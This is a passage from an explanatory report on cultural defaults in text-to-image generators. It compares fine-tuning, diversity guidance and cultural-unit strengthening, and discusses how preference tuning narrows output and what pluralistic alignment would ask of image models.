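| Away from the region's name | 0.519 | 0.326 | 0.401 |

With both nudges, F1 for Africa rose by 38%. On DollarStreet, F1 for Asia, the worst-served region, rose by only 9%, from 0.442 to 0.483.

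The table also shows that realism accounts for more of the African gain than variety does, and that most of the gain came from the real photographs. Using photographs from the region in the prompt, instead of from anywhere in the world, changed most scores by only 1% or 2%. So the photographs may mainly have steered the generator toward the way GeoDE's contributors frame an object. The collection's rules require the object to fill at least a quarter of the picture, and the guided pictures showed larger, more central objects.

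The last row comes from a simpler method that steers the picture away from the name of the region. It achieved well over half of the improvement, which fits the earlier inference that guidance exaggerates whatever sets a place apart. But it reduced variety and helped much less on DollarStreet.

In a small study, Askari Hemmat and colleagues also asked people in five countries to compare the variety in two generated sets of images, one guided and one unguided, with the variety in real photographs. Across 900 judgements, people chose the guided set as the closer match 1.44 times as often as the unguided one. The researchers call the study preliminary and warn that a different layout might give different answers. When they inspected the images themselves, they found that African cars and cooking pots looked less dilapidated in the guided set, and that pictures of bags in Europe were less likely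 to feature pretty cityscapes.

Applying the guidance at every fifth step raised the time per picture from 2.5 to 6.7 seconds. Applying it at every twenty-fifth step cut this to about 3 seconds, with an F1 of 0.384 for the worst region. The method suits products that return several pictures for each prompt. Someone who asks for a single picture would benefit only if the memory bank included other users' pictures.

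### Strengthening the units that carry culture

If a generator has the right knowledge but doesn't use it, a developer might be able to strengthen that knowledge's influence on the image. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on two multilingual models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, in *Where Culture Fades*. Someone who asks in Turkish for a traditional building presumably expects a Turkish one, but they found that such prompts often produced culturally neutral or English-biased pictures.

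Shi and colleagues collected 7,932 pictures for 15 groups of languages and regions, none of them South Asian. Two vision-language models, without access to the prompt, classify each generated picture as one of the 15 cultures or "unrecognisable". In a separate test on real photographs, this kind of automatic judging was right 91.57% of the time, compared with 94.18% for human experts. The table gives their results as the percentage of generated pictures whose culture the two models identified.

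| Prompt and change to the model | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Culture not named | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Not named, units strengthened | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| Not named, one layer retrained | 32.7 | 36.6 |
| Culture named | 44.4 | 35.6 |
| Named, cultural units masked | 12.0 | 7.7 |
| Named, random units masked | 42.5 | 33.0 |

Naming the culture raised the score considerably, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is present but plain prompts don't activate it. That can only be part of the explanation, because the judges still failed to identify more than half the pictures when the prompt named the culture. Some knowledge seems to be missing. For example, Stable Diffusion 3 failed to draw a snake boat for Johnson and colleagues.

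The researchers looked for the relevant units in the text encoder. They compared prompts with and without a cultural term, such as "Italian", and measured how strongly each layer of the encoder connected the term to the noun. The connection stood out most in layer 14 of AltDiffusion and layer 16 of PEA-Diffusion. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activity with many units, only a few of which are active at once. For each culture, they chose the units that responded often and strongly to the cultural prompts, and dropped those that also responded to the plain nouns.

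When the researchers masked these units by setting them to zero, PEA-Diffusion's score fell to 7.7%, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 cultures. Masking the same number of random units barely changed the score. But this is a weak comparison, because most units in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any given prompt. Masking equally active units with no link to culture would be a fairer test. It would also help to know whether the masked model still drew good pictures, since the judges can't identify a culture in a spoiled one.

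One method strengthens the chosen units without any retraining, by multiplying their activity by about seven. Stronger settings made pictures more recognisable up to a point, after which the score fell. Another method inserts a small trainable module at the selected layer and trains it for 2,000 steps, so that pictures from plain prompts come closer to real photographs from the culture.

Strengthening the units and retraining both improved on the original models, but naming the culture in the prompt often works as well. For AltDiffusion, naming the culture gained 21 points, compared with 7 from strengthening the units and 10 from retraining. For PEA-Diffusion, the three methods were within three points of one another. The internal changes are mainly useful for people who don't think to name their own culture, which is probably most people.

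Shi and colleagues also had 50 experts in cultural studies identify the culture in pictures and rate how well pictures fitted a stated culture. Their method scored 77.6 for fit, and the next best model scored 60.4. The experts did not take part as representatives of the 15 cultures, so this is different from asking Turks about pictures of Turkey.

A larger problem is that the automatic score rewards pictures for being recognisable. A sombrero on every Mexican, or a flag on every plate of American food, would score very well. The researchers anticipate this objection and require cultural details to suit the context and roughly match real frequencies. Experts removed stereotyped pictures from the dataset, but the score does not measure whether the generated pictures meet the same standard. One of the successful examples is a silver milk jug in a regional style, although many real milk jugs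 look much the same in Warsaw and Seoul.

Language is also only a rough indicator of a user's culture. The study links French to parts of Africa, so a French speaker in Lyon could get the wrong correction. An Indian user who writes prompts in English would get no correction.

### How the three methods compare

The table below uses the four faults from the start: the wrong object, the wrong default, too little variety and demeaning content.

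| Method | What it needs | Faults it addresses | Who judged success | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoFT | About 150 captioned local pictures and 2.5 hours of training per country | Wrong objects and demeaning content when the prompt names a country | 51 people with experience of the country | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Contextualised Vendi Score guidance | Two real photographs per object and up to 2.7 times the drawing time | Too little variety, and perhaps some demeaning content | Automatic scores, plus a small human study | One open latent diffusion model |
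| Strengthening cultural units | A labelled dataset and access to the text encoder | Wrong default, for prompts in certain languages | Vision-language models and 50 experts | AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion |

None of these studies tested a current commercial system. The companies that make those systems could test the methods themselves, but they might need to adapt them first. Vendi Score guidance, for example, depends on denoising steps, and a system that builds pictures piece by piece may have few or none.

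Nobody seems to have combined the three methods either. They address different faults, so a developer could in principle use them all, but they might interfere with one another. Strengthening cultural units makes pictures converge on recognisable features, while Vendi Score guidance makes them more varied.

### Who supplies the pictures and what they leave out

A small dataset can replace one narrow image of a culture with another. If five or six Indians choose all the pictures, the retrained model will learn their view of India, and the SCoFT paper doesn't give the contributors' region, religion or caste. Liu and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that the memorisation loss raised the average visual distance between pictures for the same new prompt from 0.317 to 0.379. But both figures come from retrained models, and without one for the original Stable Diffusion, it isn't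 clear whether retraining increased or reduced variety overall. A more direct test would be to ask the Indian version for 100 wedding pictures and count the religions and regions shown.

The researchers say their dataset needs more rigorous checking and that they focused on accuracy for named cultures rather than variety for prompts like "a photo of a person". They give only examples of the more varied people the retrained model produces for that prompt.

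Finding and captioning 30 pictures takes contributors time, and many of the pictures belong to photographers who had no part in the project. Liu and colleagues share links to the pictures because they don't own the copyright, and they acknowledge that they haven't dealt with Stable Diffusion's original use of people's images without consent. Good pictures of kalamkari would also help a generator imitate it, which one Indian participant in the 2023 focus groups feared would hurt the artisans. SCoFT needs so few pictures that the burden on contributors is fairly small, but that doesn't settle who profits from the pictures. Liu and colleagues also warn that someone could reverse the method to make a generator's pictures as offensive as possible.

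*Culture-TRIP* (2025) needs no new pictures because it has language models refine the prompt repeatedly. One of its examples is the *hangari*, a Korean object that Stable Diffusion 2 draws badly from the name alone. The method relies on language models instead of local contributors, so it carries the risks of prompt revision already described.

Gains may not extend to subjects outside the training data. Liu and colleagues show good results for bedrooms and classrooms, which were not among their nine categories, but give no scores for them. Vendi Score guidance loses most of its benefit without photographs of each new object. Shi and colleagues tested their method on 100 captions from outside their dataset. Retraining one layer raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15% to 35% and AltDiffusion's from 15% to 32%. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new subjects within the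 same 15 cultures. Strengthening the units without retraining added only seven and five points, gains small enough to be chance with 100 captions.

New models also create more work. The extra weights trained with SCoFT for Stable Diffusion 1.4 won't fit a generator with a different design, and Shi and colleagues say that developers must search for the cultural units again whenever the text encoder changes. The pictures remain usable, and communities that kept control of their own collections could license them for each new model and add to them when people noticed that something was missing.

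## Whether a single default culture can be avoided

Retraining a generator or rewording prompts can change its cultural default without removing it. A single picture can't be culturally neutral. Many pictures from one prompt can vary in the culture they show, although common training methods tend to reduce this variation. The default could also depend on the user, but so far it barely does.

### Why one picture is never neutral

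A picture of a house has to show some kind of roof. Simplifying the drawing doesn't help much to avoid a default culture, since the usual house icon has a pitched roof and a chimney, which suit Hamburg better than Jaisalmer. Mixing cultures doesn't help either, since a family like the one at DALL·E 3's picnic is itself particular and rather unusual. Pictures of people, homes and meals always involve some culture, though a few subjects, such as the moon, involve almost none.

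Careful wording can't remove a generator's defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 with "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each system had strong defaults in gender, race and skin tone for all four prompts, and the two systems tended in opposite directions. So drawing a church for "a house of worship" is a fault only when the generator does it nearly every time.

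### What a generator draws and what it can draw

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured what models draw by default separately from what they can draw on request. Their prompts covered 30 everyday objects but not people. Some prompts, such as "A table in a living room", gave no visual details, while others added one, such as glass. All four models mostly drew wooden tables by default, but some could draw glass ones when asked.

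On default variety, where 1 would mean an even spread, the largest model, FLUX.1-dev, scored 0.785 and the smallest, an open latent diffusion model, scored 0.815. The larger model followed requests better, scoring 0.326 against 0.299. These gaps are small, and the models differ in more than size. In a cleaner comparison that changed only the guidance strength in one model, raising it from 2 to 7.5 lowered default variety from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised the score for following requests from 0.261 to 0.315.

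Teotia and colleagues also compared one model's defaults with its training pictures and found a correlation of 0.85. There were exceptions. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the training data, but the model drew perched birds unless the prompt said otherwise. If cultural defaults work the same way, better data would change most of them but not all.

### How preference tuning narrows the output

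Tuning on human preferences can narrow a model's output even if the training data is balanced. The usual method rewards the model for high-scoring output and penalises it for moving away from the original model. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible solution to this trade-off for language models, and the same mathematics applies to pictures:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

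The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total. β sets how closely the tuned model stays to the original.

Suppose a model draws north Indian ceremonies for 60% of requests for "an Indian wedding" and Tamil ceremonies for 40%. The developer recruits 70 raters from the north and 30 from Tamil Nadu. Each gives 1 to the kind of wedding they know and 0 to the other, so the average score is 0.7 for the north Indian ceremony and 0.3 for the Tamil one. With β at 0.1, the north Indian ceremony gets a weight of 0.6 × e⁷, or about 658, and the Tamil one gets 0.4 × e³, or about 8. The north Indian share rises to about 99%, although 30% of the raters preferred the Tamil ceremony. Balanced training data would hardly help, because a model that started at 50:50 would still reach 98%.

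| β | North Indian share | Average pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.70 |

A larger β keeps more of the original mix, but also more of the original model's other traits, including the distorted hands that the developer may have wanted tuning to fix.

The developer could instead tune one version on the northern raters and another on the Tamil raters. Each version would draw its own group's wedding almost every time. Using the northern version for 70% of requests and the Tamil version for the rest would reproduce the split among the raters. The same narrowing would happen again within each group, so the Tamil pictures might all show the ceremony of one caste. The developer also has to decide which groups are large or distinct enough for their own reward. The cultural reward model by Chang and Chen does not separate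 groups within a country.

### Measurements in image models

Real training only approximates this formula, but image models show the effect. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using a reward model called HPS. They tested the tuned models on 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, styles, layouts and lighting. The table gives some of their results.

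| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Likeness between faces | Range of art styles | HPS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.310 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.367 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.361 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align, the researchers' method | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.343 |

The two methods that raised the HPS score most also made faces more alike and narrowed the range of styles. SRPO kept the variety, but its HPS score fell below the original model's. D²-Align improved on the original on all three measures by first correcting for the reward model's biases, such as one toward glossy pictures. So tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. However, the prompts asked for specific differences, so the test measures what the tuned models could still do on request rather than what they produce by default, and it doesn't cover culture.

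Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) addressed defaults more directly in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They found starting noise from which the prompt "A photo of a doctor" produced, for example, an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score a reward model gave the picture. When the score came from HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that had shown a non-White person ended up classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that had shown a White person were nearly always still classified as White.

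This experiment changed individual pictures without changing the model's weights, so it shows which way the rewards push pictures, but not what a tuned product would draw. It used three small, fast models. The classifier was also based on CLIP, and it compared each face with portraits of people who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. Glossier, brighter pictures might lie closer to the White portraits for reasons unrelated to race. In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures of different people. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for words like "dishonest", which makes gloss and brightness less likely to be the whole explanation.

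Some of these tastes probably come from people's votes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that the preference for attractive faces appeared in models tuned on votes, many of which started as CLIP, and attributes it to that tuning. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic preferences from voting data into reward models and then into tuned video generators.

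*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models trained on example answers can end up either too uniform or too varied, and that further training on suitable examples moves them closer to the target level of variety in both cases. A developer could try the same with an image generator by training it on a varied set of wedding pictures after preference tuning.

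### Three kinds of pluralism

If output can vary, someone has to decide how it should vary. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to fitting language models to average preferences because this treats disagreement as noise. They define three alternatives and say the definitions extend to images. The wedding examples here are not from the paper.

| Kind of pluralism | What the system does | "An Indian wedding" | Main difficulty |
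|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives every reasonable answer | A set of pictures covering several religions and regions | Someone must decide what counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Follows a perspective that the user names | A Syrian Christian wedding in Kerala, if the user asks for one | Broad labels invite stereotypes |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | About 80 Hindu weddings in 100 | Someone must choose the population, and small groups seldom appear |

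Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A language model can fit several views into one paragraph, but a single picture can't show five weddings at once and still work as a picture of a wedding, so Overton pluralism needs a product that returns several pictures.

Showing a range can conflict with matching a population's proportions, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Sikhs were about 1.7% of India's population at the 2011 census. A generator that matched that share would include a Sikh wedding in about 7% of sets of four pictures of Indian weddings. A generator designed to show the range might include one in every set, which would make Sikh weddings look far more common than they are.

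The distributional definition is also ambiguous for pictures. Applied literally, it means drawing what Indians would draw if asked to draw a wedding. That could differ a lot from the weddings Indians actually hold, because people can recognise their country in an idealised image, as Swiss people do in Alpine scenes. Some audits use actual frequencies instead. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) does this for the United States. It uses prompts that mention a surname, a place or a job, and compares the people drawn with census figures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census. Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. This method works for surnames and jobs because the government counts them, but nobody keeps similar figures on everyday clothing.

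Sorensen and colleagues also discuss juries, in which each rater's score stays separate until a stated rule combines them. Suppose the wedding raters see a third picture, of guests eating, and everyone gives it 0.6. Averaging the scores still selects the north Indian ceremony, at 0.7. Going by the least satisfied rater's score selects the meal, because the Tamil raters give the north Indian ceremony 0. The second rule stops the majority from ignoring the minority, but the result is still a single default, and probably a bland one.

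Who the raters should be remains an open question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says developers should state whether they aim to match everyone, one country or a subgroup. It also identifies a lack of research on showing the range of reasonable answers within a named group. That gap matters a great deal for pictures of India, which tend to show upper-caste people by default. A generator could offer a Hindu, a Muslim and a Christian wedding and appear varied, yet show only prosperous, upper-caste families.

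### Whether the default follows the prompt's language

A generator could also have different defaults for different users, and the language of the prompt is the easiest clue to who they are. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (November 2026) tested whether the prompt's language already changes the defaults. It looked at values instead of buildings or clothes, using six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures. One is power distance, or how far people accept unequal authority.

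The prompts describe situations that could go either way, such as a family setting the rules for their home. A father could announce the rules while his children stand and listen, or everyone could write them together at a table. The researchers gave 960 of these prompts to six systems: Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, HiDream-O1-Image, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. All six received English and Chinese versions, and the first three, which are commercial, also received Hindi and Thai. Vision-language models then looked for evidence of each value in the pictures:

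value score = (pictures showing only value A − pictures showing only value B) / pictures showing A, B or both

A score of 1 means that every picture with any evidence showed only value A, and −1 means that every one showed only value B.

The six systems mostly leaned the same way, towards equality, individual autonomy, care over competition, long-term thinking and enjoyment. Changing the prompt from English to Chinese shifted no dimension by more than 0.09 on average. For Hindi, the median shift was 0.07. Naming a country had a larger effect. With English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States moved the power distance score 0.31 towards hierarchy and the individualism score 0.22 towards the group. Even then, most scores stayed on the same side of zero.

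The automatic judgements agreed with human reviewers on 84.2% of decisions for a sample of 60 pictures, so the small effect of language is fairly believable. It is less clear that the shared values are Western. Parents sitting beside their children counted as evidence of equality, but parents in Delhi and Beijing also sit beside their children, and posed photographs anywhere tend to show people getting on well. Scoring real family photographs from several countries the same way would help separate values from the conventions of photography.

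Moving a picture closer to a country's survey scores can also introduce a stereotype. In one example set in China, a guest bows slightly and offers something with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit, a buttoned jacket associated with the Mao era. The benchmark counts this as a shift towards hierarchy, which matches China's score in Hofstede's system, but many Chinese viewers might find the picture dated.

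The language of a prompt seems to have little effect on its own on which culture a generator depicts, as Shi and colleagues also found. A developer who wants the default culture to match the language would therefore have to build that in.

### Do non-Western models remove the default?

If a default comes mainly from the data and the raters, a model built in another country might have a different one. *VABench* (2025) suggests that this happens with video models. It reports that Google's Veo 3 mostly generated people who looked Caucasian, while Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, mostly generated people who looked Asian. This observation came from inspecting samples, and the paper gives no counts.

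Audits suggest that a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee a Chinese default. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared the faces drawn by eight Western and Chinese image generators with the populations they mainly serve. About 91% of people in China are Han Chinese, but most of the Chinese models drew Asian faces less often than that. Hunyuan, from Tencent, drew them substantially more often than the others. HiDream-O1-Image also comes from a Chinese company, but its pictures showed much the same values as those from American systems. Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, was among the models that drew social activities more faithfully for the Global North than for other regions. Perhaps these models learned from many of the same English-captioned web pictures as Western ones.

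Where a local model does differ, it seems to replace one default with another. Hunyuan's faces may suit most users in China, but the label "Asian" doesn't distinguish Han people from Uyghurs or Tibetans, and China's minorities number more than 100 million. The model also keeps its default when people use it abroad, so someone in Lagos who switches from Veo to Seedance gets a different foreign default.

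There is no comparable evidence for Indian-built models such as Kalaido, so nobody can say whether their unmarked "person" is Indian, or which Indian.

### Four ways of choosing a default

Better global data would help every user without any effort on their part. It would also fill gaps in what a generator can draw, which prompting cannot do. But someone would still have to choose the proportions. If pictures of "a house" followed the world's population, about one in six would be in India. People in Pune would still see mostly foreign houses, and so would people in Ohio. Preference tuning could then undo the balance, as it did in the wedding example.

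Locally built models give people in a region more say over how an ordinary kitchen or classroom is depicted. Their developers can find photographs that a company in California wouldn't know to look for, and local users can hold the developers to account more easily. But these models cost money to build, and they can still treat one culture within a country as the default. A model built in Delhi could present prosperous north Indian life as typical of the whole country, and users might trust it more than an American model because it was Indian.

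A product could also set the default from the user's situation. A teacher in Chennai who asks for "a classroom" probably wants one that her pupils would recognise. Asking her where the scene takes place takes a few seconds and lets her answer "Norway" if the lesson is about Norway. Guessing from her location avoids the question but is much riskier. If the product silently added "in India" to her prompt, she would get the stereotypes that prompts naming a country produce. It would also make the same guess for a Muslim pupil, a Dalit colleague and a tourist. A product that guesses should at least display its assumption next to the picture, with a button to change it.

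The remaining option is to let users specify what they want. This respects their choices, requires no personal data and avoids rules like the one that put Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. It can work for values as well as objects. *Whose Values Are Generated?* tested the effect of adding a concrete detail that expressed a value, such as a speaker nervously reading from a script. Automatic judges found the intended value in 56% to 90% of pictures made with such a detail, depending on the dimension, and in 17% to 51% of those made without it.

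But the extra work falls mostly on people whose lives are far from the default, and they have to notice that something is missing before they can ask for it. A church in place of a mosque is easy to notice, but few people would look at a friendly family around a table and ask who normally sets the rules.
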